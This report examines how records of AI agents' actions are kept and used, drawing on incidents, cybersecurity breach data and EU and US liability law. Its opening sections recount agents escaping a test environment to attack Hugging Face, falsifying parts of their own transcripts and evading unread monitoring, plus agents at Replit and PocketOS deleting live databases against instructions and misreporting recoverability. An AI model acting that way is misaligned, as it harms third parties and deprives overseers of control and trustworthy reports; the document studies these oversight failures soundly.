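In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

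OpenAI had a great deal of evidence, including transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, the contents of the message board, and alerts from its security tools. The table lists the main signals described in OpenAI's August 2026 technical report.

| Date | What people or tools at OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | Agents kept using the message board in June |
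| 27 June | A security tool detected suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to agents in a test who were using a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of a shared service | Staff rebuilt the service, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity | Staff stopped the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

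The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. The alert on 19 July came six days after the break-in ended. By then, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had announced an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice signals and to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner, but its report only partly explains why they didn't and gives no reason for the on-call staff's advice on 27 June. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the report for including none of the employees' reasoning. Suspicious network activity may have looked routine in a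 test of hacking skills.

The report explains more clearly how information failed to reach the people who needed it. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that it existed or understand why it mattered. OpenAI also had a system that monitored models' written reasoning, but had focused it on agents that write code for the company, not on research runs. The agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into the company's categories of safety or security incidents, so responding to it required several specialist teams.

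OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, the transcripts contained enough information for a warning, but the company lacked a system to read them. OpenAI improved its searches after it knew what to look for, so the estimate probably overstates how well the new system would have worked. An alert also helps only if someone responds by stopping the test, and no one did so after the alert on 27 June.

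OpenAI and Hugging Face needed records from both companies to connect their investigations. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. This resembles Varian's weakest-link case, since poor records at either company could have left the attack unattributed for longer.

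Most of OpenAI's promised changes concern monitoring its models and responding to flagged activity. It has extended its monitoring of written reasoning to training and evaluation runs for its most advanced models, and aims to monitor reasoning whenever a model has access to tools. It wants to notify staff within 30 minutes after the system flags concerning activity, and to page them at any hour in the most severe cases. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a flag is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds, and defining who has the authority to stop them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company is watching more closely which tools agents use.

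This is reactive investment, or protection added after an incident, so it can't show whether OpenAI had been patient, neglectful or too optimistic. The 30-minute rule is more informative because it changes what happens when staff are unsure, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't think a lack of data was the main problem.

### What outsiders could see

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to work at its offices for six days over three visits. The investigators eventually received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. This was too much to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR says that these agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and that it cannot rule out that they lied.

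The investigators used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models, or roughly $300 per transcript, though this includes the cost of their experiments. *Insights Generator* put the cost of analysing a collection of traces at $5 to $44. Reading traces can therefore cost far more when many agents work together for days.

Even these records had gaps. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available, so the investigators had to estimate them. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. In about 7% of transcripts, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions, mostly as experiments. However, OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs available to its graders and monitors. The two statements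 may refer to different sets of records. Either way, the falsified entries are a practical reason to keep an agent's records where the agent can't write to them.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except the description of the work's scope and terms. METR says that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the earlier incidents in training, so METR had no mandate to examine why staff had not acted on the warnings.

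Outside researchers found more without access to OpenAI's files. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters article, reports that in September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to probe Hugging Face's systems as early as 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed this event in its report, but other researchers thought the activity went further than the report described. Neither they nor OpenAI found evidence that this probing was part of the July break-in.

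Agents linked to OpenAI had also interfered with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Two unnamed people told Reuters that OpenAI's employees learned that their AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found the activity. If that is right, OpenAI's own review had missed it. Outsiders can find such activity when agents leave evidence on public systems, but not when the only evidence is in a company's private logs.

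### Two deleted databases

The best-known incidents at deployers are much simpler. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. The agent deleted a live database containing records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to make no changes. It then reported that the deletion could not be undone, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data.

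Lemkin could read his conversation with the agent, and he published parts of it. Replit ran the agent and hosted the database, so it held the more detailed technical records. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised an investigation and said that Replit would separate test databases from live ones. The executives whose data disappeared had no access to the full conversation or the technical records.

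In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The founder, Jer Crane, said the agent was running in the coding program Cursor on a Claude model, and that it erased the database and its backups in nine seconds with a single command to Railway, the company's hosting provider. Crane had a record of the conversation, including the agent's explanation when he asked what it had done. Railway had received the command and controlled the storage, and it later recovered the data. The rental companies had to rely on what Crane and Railway told them.

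In both cases, the agent's account was a poor substitute for a log. Replit's agent was wrong about whether the data could be recovered. The PocketOS agent generated its explanation after the event, so it was not a record of what caused the command.

These cases also suggest that more logging is sometimes not worth its cost. The owners discovered the damage quickly and knew which agent had caused it. A fuller trace might have explained the agent's choice, but tighter permissions, a confirmation step or separate backups would have done more to limit the loss. A firm with a small budget could reasonably fund those first.

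### Missing, unread and closed records

An investigator may find that a record is missing (nobody made it), unread (nobody used it in time) or closed (the people who need it can't see it). A firm with missing records needs to log more. If records go unread, the firm needs people or software to review them and the authority to act. When records are closed, customers, victims or independent investigators need some right of access.

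| | Missing | Unread | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Only in part, such as the time of each action | Yes, for weeks | Mostly, with limited access for invited investigators |
| Replit | No sign that this was the main problem | No, the owner noticed quickly | Partly, since Replit held the technical records |
| PocketOS | No sign that this was the main problem | No, the owner noticed quickly | Partly, since several companies held them |

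The investment and timing models mainly explain why firms lack records, but missing records were not the main problem in any of these three incidents. The evidence that firms lack records comes from the scans and surveys, which are the weakest sources here.

The same models only partly explain why firms leave records unread. Reviewing logs costs money, so a firm can underinvest in it for the same reasons. OpenAI's case partly fits this explanation, because Hugging Face suffered much of the damage. But the agents had also compromised OpenAI's own systems before 5 July, so the company had a direct interest in stopping them. The models also treat a firm as a single decision-maker, so they leave out cases where an on-call employee knows about a message board and a senior manager doesn't.

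Unread logs also weaken the case for buying more. In the earlier example, full logging costs $30,000 a year and saves society $40,000 because staff find faults sooner. If staff acted on the logs in only half of all incidents, the saving would fall to $20,000, less than the logging costs. Society would break even if staff acted on them in three-quarters of incidents. A firm that knows nobody will read its logs may be right not to keep them, although it might do better to keep them and hire someone to read them.

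Liability models are most useful for explaining why a firm would keep an incriminating trace private. But OpenAI also removed details to protect its intellectual property, and publishing a working attack method could help criminals. OpenAI invited METR in, which a firm concerned only with its legal exposure might not have done. We can't tell from these incidents how much of the secrecy is due to fear of liability.

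### Which incidents become public

An incident becomes public only if someone notices it, links it to an agent and is willing to talk about it. Hugging Face itself detected the break-in and announced it before OpenAI knew of its own role. Lemkin and Crane were founders who could publish their own accounts. Firms also have some freedom to stay silent. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the break-in.

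This selection probably makes missing records look rarer than they are, because a firm that can't reconstruct what its agent did will find it hard to report the incident. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 incidents occur and good records exist for 100 of them. If 30% of the well-recorded incidents become public but only 3% of the others do, the public will hear of 30 incidents with good records and 27 without. Good records would then exist for more than half of the known incidents but only a tenth of all incidents.

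Public incidents also tend to be dramatic. A deleted database is obvious within minutes, whereas a small payment to the wrong account or an error in a customer's file may go unnoticed for months. Records would probably be more useful for failures that are hard to notice, so the public cases may understate the value of logging. They may also overstate it, because unusually large losses make any precaution look worthwhile. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from a list of incidents without also knowing how many tasks agents complete safely.

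Disclosing one incident can discourage later disclosures. METR says that while drafting its report, it considered whether criticism would make other developers less willing to invite outsiders in after a serious incident. It stands by its conclusions, but the concern affected some editorial decisions.

Sampling ordinary tasks would avoid much of this bias. An auditor could choose 200 completed tasks at random from each of several firms and try to establish what the agent did, who authorised it and whether anyone reviewed it. The results would include firms whose agents had never made the news, if those firms agreed to take part.

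## Evidence from cybersecurity: missing logs and spending after breaches

Companies that investigate computer break-ins have counted missing logs across hundreds of cases, but nobody has yet done this for AI agents. Economists have also studied whether firms spend on security before or after a breach. A 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service showed what can happen when a vendor charges extra for detailed logs. This evidence concerns attacks on ordinary computer systems, so only some of it applies to agents.

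### How often the evidence is missing

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, could not determine how the attacker got in for 34% of the intrusions it investigated in 2024. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025* (2025) says that many things can cause this, but that such a large share points to possible gaps in firms' logging and detection. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers the following year, but breaks down entry points only for cases where investigators found one.

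Software flaws were the entry point in 33% of the explained intrusions in 2024, but those cases made up only about 22% of all intrusions. Because the published percentages leave out unexplained intrusions, a firm that uses those percentages to decide what to fix first is relying on the cases with the best evidence.

The security company Sophos reviewed 413 cases from 2024 and found that logs were missing in 47% of them (Shier, Gunn and Wood, 2025, *It takes two*). The table shows the main reasons they were missing.

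| Reason | Share of all cases | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable to investigators | 20% | Turning logging on, or making existing logs accessible |
| Cleared by attackers | 17% | Keeping a copy where the attacker could not reach it |
| Not kept long enough | 7% | Longer retention |

The largest category, "unavailable", is also the vaguest, because it could describe logs that the firm never kept or logs on a machine that investigators could not get into. Only the first case clearly reflects a decision not to keep records.

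Firms also have some control over whether attackers can delete their logs. Mandiant recommends sending logs to a central system, so that they survive if an intruder wipes the original machine, and setting an alert for when a source stops sending them. In one case Mandiant investigated, ransomware from the Akira group encrypted a firm's network logs along with its servers, and the firm then struggled to work out what data the attackers had stolen.

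The share of cases in which attackers disable or wipe logs varies a lot between reports. Sophos (2023) reviewed 232 cases from January 2022 to mid-2023 and found logs missing in nearly 42%. Attackers had disabled or wiped them in 82% of those, or about 34% of all cases. That is twice the share in 2024, but only the 2024 cases include customers whose systems Sophos was already monitoring.

Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025. Logs were missing in between 29.35% and 59% of them. The report gives no exact overall share, but ranks the problem below a lack of multifactor authentication (59%) and above unprotected systems (29.35%). Retention problems doubled from the year before, so their share rose from 7% to about 9% if the number of cases doubled, or to about 14% if the share itself did. The main cause was firewalls that by default kept logs for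 only seven days, and in some cases for 24 hours.

Missing logs make it harder to prevent the next attack. In 42% of the cases in the 2026 report, Sophos knew that the attacker had used stolen or guessed credentials but not how the attacker had obtained them. Depending on how, the firm might need to train its staff to recognise fraudulent emails, remove malicious software from a laptop or change a password that a criminal had bought online. Böhme and Moore's model of waiting assumes that an attack reveals which weakness to fix, but many of these attacks didn't reveal that.

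A firm can also have logs that omit a detail investigators need. Mandiant describes a client whose configuration made all traffic from one part of its network to the cloud appear to come from a single address. The log included the traffic, but investigators could not tell which machines were compromised. The log had good coverage but poor fidelity, in the terms Nian and colleagues use for AI agents.

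### How long to keep a log

Mandiant reports dwell time, which is how long attackers were present before anyone detected them. A log can show the start of an intrusion only if the firm has kept it for at least that long, so these figures can be used to estimate what longer retention would achieve. Adding up the shares for 2025 gives the following results, assuming that investigators save the logs on the day of detection and that the logs cover the right machines.

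| Logs kept for | Share of intrusions whose start the logs would reach |
|---|---|
| One week | 42% |
| 30 days | 62% |
| Six months | 88% |
| One year | 94% |

Doubling log retention from six months to a year would capture the start of only about 6% more intrusions. Stopping at six months may therefore be sensible, especially for a firm that spies are unlikely to target. In the espionage cases, the median dwell time was 122 days, so 90 days of logs would miss the start of more than half. In cases involving a hidden program called BRICKSTORM, the average was 393 days. Mandiant reports that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days to save money, and that even 360 days of logs would miss the start of the average BRICKSTORM intrusion.

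At the other extreme, the median dwell time in Sophos' 2026 report was three days. A seven-day firewall log would have reached back to the start of at least half of those attacks. However, 84% of Sophos' customers employ fewer than 1,000 people, and its figures include many attacks that its staff caught early. The right retention period therefore depends on who is likely to attack a firm and how quickly the firm would notice.

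The table probably overstates how well short log retention works. Investigators measure dwell time from the earliest evidence they can find. A firm that deletes its logs after 90 days may have no evidence of anything earlier, so some long intrusions would look short.

Mandiant recommends keeping logs selectively. Security software on laptops and servers typically holds detailed activity data for only seven to 30 days, and extending that can be prohibitively expensive. Mandiant suggests copying a filtered selection to cheaper storage, starting with logins, programs that ran, access to sensitive systems and changes in users' privileges. For network devices, it recommends keeping logs of administrators' actions for at least a year, security events for 90 days and background information for 30 days. Mandiant sells investigations and would benefit from better evidence, but it still treats much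 of the data as not worth keeping for long.

Firms also have a private reason to keep logs, which the liability models leave out. Missing logs can increase a firm's costs after a breach instead of hiding its responsibility. Mandiant warns that a firm that cannot tell how much data an attacker stole may have to assume the worst. If the law requires the firm to notify people whose data was exposed, it may have to write to 100,000 customers even if the attacker copied only 2,000 files.

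### Firms that were breached and hired help

Every firm in these figures had a suspected or confirmed attack and was paying for outside help. This selection could make the share of missing logs too high, because firms with excellent records may handle a break-in themselves, or too low, because firms with no records may never learn that they were attacked. Sophos also excluded cases it could not clarify sufficiently, which probably removed some with the poorest evidence.

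The price of an investigation can affect how many incidents are recorded. Attempts to take over business email accounts rose fourfold in Sophos' 2026 data. Sophos suspects this was because it had started selling investigations by the hour, so firms could afford to look into smaller incidents. The increase may therefore not mean that the attacks themselves quadrupled.

The cases also include only firms that turned out to need logs. In the earlier example, logging is worthwhile for society only if the yearly chance of an incident is above 3.75%. If every firm faced a 2% chance and kept no logs, logs would be missing in every incident, yet no firm would have underinvested. The 47% in Sophos' 2024 cases is therefore compatible with widespread underinvestment or with none.

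Some Sophos customers pay for continuous monitoring, while others call its emergency team after something goes wrong. In 2024, Shier and colleagues found logs missing in 39% of the monitored cases and 66% of the emergency cases. Ransomware made up 29% of the monitored cases and 65% of the emergency ones. For attacks that did not involve ransomware, the median dwell time was one day in the monitored cases and 11.5 days in the emergency ones.

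These gaps are large, but monitoring did not necessarily cause all of them. Firms that buy monitoring may already be better organised, and they refer minor incidents that other firms would ignore, while emergency calls tend to follow disasters. Sophos also sells the monitoring service. Still, the difference in missing logs makes sense, because a firm that pays someone to read its logs has a reason to make sure they exist. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, left extensive records, but these did little good while nobody acted on them.

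Firms can sometimes limit or prevent an attack without good logs. Cisco Talos (2026) lists critical logging gaps among the weaknesses that enabled one intrusion, along with exposed management ports and accounts with excessive privileges. Responders still contained the attack before it reached the ransomware stage, and closing the exposed ports might have prevented it.

### Spending before and after a breach

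The breach reports show what firms lacked when they were attacked, but not whether they would have been better off spending earlier. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) studies that question by comparing US health-care organisations that invested in security before a failure with those that invested in response to one. It uses a hazard model, which estimates how an organisation's characteristics affect its chance of a failure at a given time, if it has not already had one.

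Kwon and Johnson found that proactive security investment was associated with fewer later failures than reactive investment, and was more cost-effective. The benefit was smaller when an outside requirement prompted the investment than when the organisation invested voluntarily.

This is evidence against waiting, at least in health care. Investing after an attack may work less well because organisations buy in a hurry or learn little from the attack. The result for required spending could mean that organisations do the minimum to satisfy a rule, or that rules mostly affect organisations with less to gain because the others had already invested.

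The study's main weakness is that organisations chose when to invest. Those that spent early may have had better managers, more careful staff or fewer attackers, and might have suffered fewer failures anyway. Monitoring biases the results in the other direction, because organisations that buy it will find breaches that others miss. Counting failures also leaves out most of the benefit of logs, because they mainly reduce the harm from an incident.

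In *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (2025), Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues matched breaches at US firms to the firms' online job advertisements. They used a difference-in-differences method, comparing the change at breached firms with the change over the same period at firms that had not been breached. After a breach, firms became about two percentage points more likely to advertise a cybersecurity job.

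The average breached firm was willing to spend an additional $61,961 a year on wages for cybersecurity, public relations and legal staff combined, which is less than a typical security analyst earns in the United States. The average combines many firms that advertised no extra jobs with a few that advertised several. Firms often sought public relations staff before cybersecurity staff, so some of the money went towards repairing their reputations, which would do little for customers whose data had leaked.

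Job advertisements are an incomplete measure of security spending. A firm can advertise a job and not fill it, or respond to a breach by buying software, hiring a contractor or turning on logging features it already had. The study is good evidence that breaches cause some investment in security, but it does not show whether firms had deliberately waited to invest or had been neglectful or overconfident.

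A breach at another firm is a better test, because only some of these firms would react to it. *The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance* (Ashraf, 2022) examines how US public companies responded when a similar company suffered a data breach. Companies that had not been breached themselves tended to strengthen their internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in their accounts. This response fits a company that was watching for new information about its risk, but not one that had never thought about the subject, unless its auditor or board raised it after seeing the news.

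Internal controls are a rough proxy for logs. A public company must assess its controls over financial reporting every year, and auditors often examine them, but a small private firm that uses an AI agent may face no such review. Similar companies may also improve their controls at the same time for other reasons, such as a new type of attack that threatens all of them.

Investors give companies another reason to pay attention to security. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms*, found that when attackers took customers' financial information, shareholders lost much more than the direct costs of the attack. Attacks also affected the share prices of other companies in the same industry. A listed company may therefore bear more of the harm than its repair bills reflect, which narrows the gap between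 its interest and society's, but only if the attack becomes public.

### Microsoft's premium logs

A firm may also go without logs because its supplier charges extra for them. Microsoft's email service could record each time someone opened a message in a mailbox, but customers needed a more expensive plan to see those records. The US State Department had bought that plan, and its security team had written a rule, called "Big Yellow Taxi", that searched the records for unusual access.

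In mid-June 2023, the rule raised an alarm. The State Department alerted Microsoft, which traced the activity to Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to China. The group had obtained a Microsoft signing key created in 2016 and used it to forge the digital passes that open mailboxes. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and private experts, investigated the case. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that the attackers entered mailboxes at 22 organisations, affecting more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They could read some of the mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

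The Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, and criticised it for relying on a customer to notice the theft of such an important key. Microsoft said in September 2023 that it had no logs showing how the key was stolen because of its retention policies, and the Board found that Microsoft still did not know how it happened.

Other victims benefited from a log that the State Department had paid for. In Varian's terms, this was a best-shot case, because one customer's alarm was enough to expose an attack on all of them. Suppose each of 22 organisations has a 5% chance of having both the detailed logs and a rule that would detect the attack. The chance that at least one detects it is then about 68%. If each organisation's chance rises to 10%, the combined chance rises to about 90%. But a customer deciding whether to pay for the better plan would count only its own five-point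 improvement.

Microsoft was better placed than any customer to take account of these shared benefits because it served all of them, but it also earned money from the more expensive plan. Charging for logs is not always wasteful, since many customers would never read them and would otherwise help pay to store them. But Microsoft had already built the logging system, so showing the records to another customer may have cost it much less than the price it charged. If so, some customers went without logs that were worth more than they cost to provide.

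In July 2023, about a month after the State Department reported the breach, Microsoft said it would give customers on its standard plan more detailed logs at no extra charge. It also raised the default retention period for these customers' logs from 90 to 180 days. By February 2024, it had made the expanded logs available to all US federal agencies that used its audit service, regardless of plan. The Board recommended that cloud providers agree on a minimum standard for logs and supply them by default at no extra charge.

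Microsoft's quick change suggests that cost was not the main obstacle, or that bad publicity and government pressure made the old price too hard to defend. It is also another case of investment following an incident, this time by a vendor on behalf of its customers. But giving customers more logs does not ensure that anyone uses them. The State Department detected the attack because it had both the records and a rule to search them, and Microsoft's change gave customers only the records.

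### How far this applies to AI agents

One firm's trace could protect other users of the same model, much as the State Department's alarm protected other Microsoft customers, but only if the firm reported the problem and the model's developer warned them.

Poor protection is also hard to see in both cases, sometimes even for the firm itself. Multifactor authentication was absent or badly configured in 59% of the cases in Sophos' 2026 report, and some of those organisations wrongly believed they had turned it on. A deployer could make the same mistake with an agent whose logging is on but omits message content and approvals by default. The deployer would discover the gap only when it tried to reconstruct a task.

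In Mandiant's 2025 cases, 52% of organisations detected the intrusion themselves, 34% heard about it from an outsider, such as the police or a security company, and 14% heard from the attacker, usually in a ransom note. AI agents can cause harm without an attacker, for example by misreading account numbers. There is then no attacker to alert the firm, and the police are unlikely to be looking for the error. Such mistakes could therefore go unnoticed for longer than many attacks, which strengthens the case for keeping records of payments and approvals for many months.

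Logs are also easier to protect when there is no attacker, since ordinary errors don't usually come with an attempt to erase the evidence. Attackers cleared the logs in 17% of Sophos cases, but that figure is probably a poor guide to what agents would do. It is still somewhat relevant, because prompt injection involves an attacker and some of OpenAI's agents falsified small parts of their own transcripts.

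Agents also produce much more data per task than a firewall records per connection. At 10,000 rounds of work a day, the supply-chain system that Yu and colleagues measured would generate roughly 204 terabytes a year, or between 6 and 43 terabytes if the firm could remove as much repetition as Yu and colleagues did in other systems. Mandiant's approach of keeping different records for different periods would cost less. A deployer could keep full traces for 30 days, but keep instructions, approvals, payments and model versions for a year. In the invoice case, the firm could then answer the main questions when the supplier complained after six weeks, although it might not be able to explain the model's error.

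The vendor often holds part of an agent's record, as Microsoft did with its customers' email. A developer that showed the model's full reasoning, or changes to its safeguards, only to customers on an expensive plan would repeat Microsoft's old practice of reserving some logs for customers who paid more. The developer might also be at fault for an incident, which would give it another reason not to share the record.

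None of these studies measures the level of security spending or logging that would be best for society. Mandiant and Sophos count what was missing among victims, Kwon and Johnson compare how investments made at different times affected the organisations that made them, and Bana and Ashraf measure how firms react. To estimate the best level, a researcher would need to know how much one more dollar of logging reduces harm to everyone, including people who never hear of the breach. Ayres and Levitt came close to this for LoJack because they could compare car theft in cities with and without the device.

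Microsoft's change could be studied in a similar way, because customers on the standard plan gained detailed logs that those on the expensive plan already had. With access to Microsoft's data, a researcher could compare how quickly the two groups detected intrusions before and after the change, and how much harm spread to their customers and suppliers. The comparison would also have to include the cost of storing and reading the additional logs. An AI developer could run a better-controlled test by giving full traces to a random selection of its customers and comparing how long they and the remaining customers took to find and correct their agents' mistakes.

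## Evidence from courts and statutes: liability rules and the keeping of records

In the liability models, a firm whose AI agent caused harm could be better off without records unless courts held their absence against it. In practice, whether courts do so depends on why the record is missing. European and US rules both penalise a firm for withholding a record in court, and US rules also penalise destroying one after a lawsuit becomes foreseeable. But neither set of rules usually penalises a firm merely for never making the record.

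### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, sets common rules for compensating people harmed by defective products. It counts software as a product and covers products that companies first put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Liability is strict, but an injured person must still prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it.

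Suppose an AI agent deletes ten years of photographs while organising a family's files, and the agent's developer holds the trace. If the family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", as long as the request is proportionate and trade secrets are protected. Under the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, this can include new documents compiled from existing evidence. The developer might therefore have to turn raw logs into a readable account of what the agent did.

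If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. In an example from the recitals, a product breaks such a rule because it lacks the means to log its operation where EU or national law requires them. If the family establishes a defect and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage.

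Another presumption applies when a case is still too difficult to prove after disclosure, for instance because of technical complexity. The family would then have to show only that a defect likely existed or that it likely caused the damage. According to the recitals, the family would not have to explain how the AI system works or why its workings make the case hard to prove. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, but only with evidence.

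A developer that never kept a trace has nothing to disclose, and the directive's wording suggests that the presumption for failing to disclose would not apply, although courts have yet to interpret it. Unless another law required the product to log, the family would have to show that a defect was likely without the best evidence of one. The directive's presumption is therefore narrower than the one in the earlier logging example, which applied whenever the firm could not produce adequate records. The recital on logging also concerns what a product can record, so a developer might satisfy it with a good logging function and still delete the logs after a week.

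The directive does give developers reasons to keep records. A company that supplied a defective component can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the main product's design or the main manufacturer's instructions. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can then pursue the others. In both cases, a record of what passed between the companies could be worth a lot of money. An attacker's involvement does not reduce a developer's liability to the injured person, so a developer whose agent obeyed hidden instructions in an email could not reduce that liability by blaming the sender.

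These disputes can arise long after a typical log has been deleted. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but generally no more than ten years after the product went on the market. A developer that deletes traces after 30 days would often have none left when a claim arrived. Keeping every trace for ten years would be expensive and hard to reconcile with privacy law, but a developer could keep model versions, test results and records of known faults for that long.

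### Who the directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. The family could claim for its photographs, but the supplier whose payment went to the wrong account could not claim, and neither could the companies that lost business data in the Replit and PocketOS incidents. Leaking an email does not destroy or corrupt data, so the victim could claim only if the leak led to a covered harm. Data protection law might offer a separate remedy.

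The directive also applies mainly to manufacturers, importers and sellers. A bank that buys an agent and uses it as intended would usually not be liable under the directive, even if it kept poor records. The bank would count as a manufacturer if it developed the agent for its own use, or if it substantially modified a purchased agent outside the original developer's control and put it into service.

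A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have reached more deployers. The European Commission introduced it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It concerned claims based on fault, such as a claim that a bank carelessly let its agent act without any checks. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, describes its presumption of causality, under which a victim who proved harm and fault would not have had to prove the link between them. The directive would also have let courts order companies that provide or use high-risk AI systems to disclose or preserve evidence, and presume a breach of duty if they refused. But such an order could not have produced records that a deployer had never made.

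The new Product Liability Directive has no outcome data yet because it starts to apply only on 9 December 2026. EU countries must then publish final judgments from their higher courts, and the European Commission must evaluate the directive by 9 December 2030. Judgments alone will not show whether developers log more. A better test would compare agents sold to consumers with similar agents sold only to businesses, before and after the start date, since the directive exposes developers to far more claims over consumer agents. Changes to the EU's other AI rules at the same time would complicate the comparison.

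### Deleting a record and never making one

In US federal courts, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic records, but only if a party should have kept the record because a lawsuit had begun or was foreseeable, failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side's case, the court can order measures to repair the harm. The court can tell the jury to assume the record was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or decide the case against that party, only if the party intended to keep the evidence from its opponent.

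In the invoice case, suppose the supplier's lawyer writes to the firm six weeks after the payment. If the firm's logs never had a field for approvals, no approval records were lost, so Rule 37(e) does not apply. If the firm routinely deletes traces after 30 days and had no reason to expect a dispute, it has probably done nothing wrong either. But once the letter arrives, the firm must stop routinely deleting anything relevant, which is called a litigation hold.

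| What happened to the record | EU Product Liability Directive | US federal courts |
|---|---|---|
| The firm never made it | Court presumes a defect if the law required the product to be able to log; otherwise the claimant may need to show that a defect or causal link was likely | No penalty under Rule 37(e) |
| The firm deleted it before any dispute was foreseeable | Unclear; probably similar to never making it | Usually no penalty |
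| The firm deleted it after a dispute began | National law may add penalties | Measures to repair the harm, and severe penalties if the firm meant to deprive its opponent of evidence |
| The firm has it but refuses to disclose it | Court presumes a defect | Court can order disclosure and penalise refusal |

The US approach makes sense as a way to treat both sides in a lawsuit fairly, since a court can't easily know what a record would have contained if nobody made it. It also spares firms from recording everything in case someone sues. But it gives them little reason to start recording before an incident.

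### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

Existing records can become costly once a lawsuit begins, as one copyright case shows. The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build their AI systems. Logs of ChatGPT's answers became important evidence because they could show how often it reproduced the newspaper's work.

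On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to stop deleting ChatGPT's output logs and to store separately any it would normally have erased. OpenAI asked her to reconsider or narrow the order, but she refused within days, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the New York Times's request inappropriate and said the company would fight any demand that compromised its users' privacy. His objection had some merit, because the order covered conversations that users expected OpenAI to delete.

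OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, according to TechRound, about four and a half months after it began. Willison (2025) noted that logs already saved under the order would remain accessible and that OpenAI still had to keep data from accounts the Times had flagged.

OpenAI also had to hand over logs. It proposed searching for conversations that involved the newspapers and producing only those, but the court ordered a sample of 20 million. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that decision in January 2026 and rejected OpenAI's privacy argument. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs and put off deciding whether to penalise the company.

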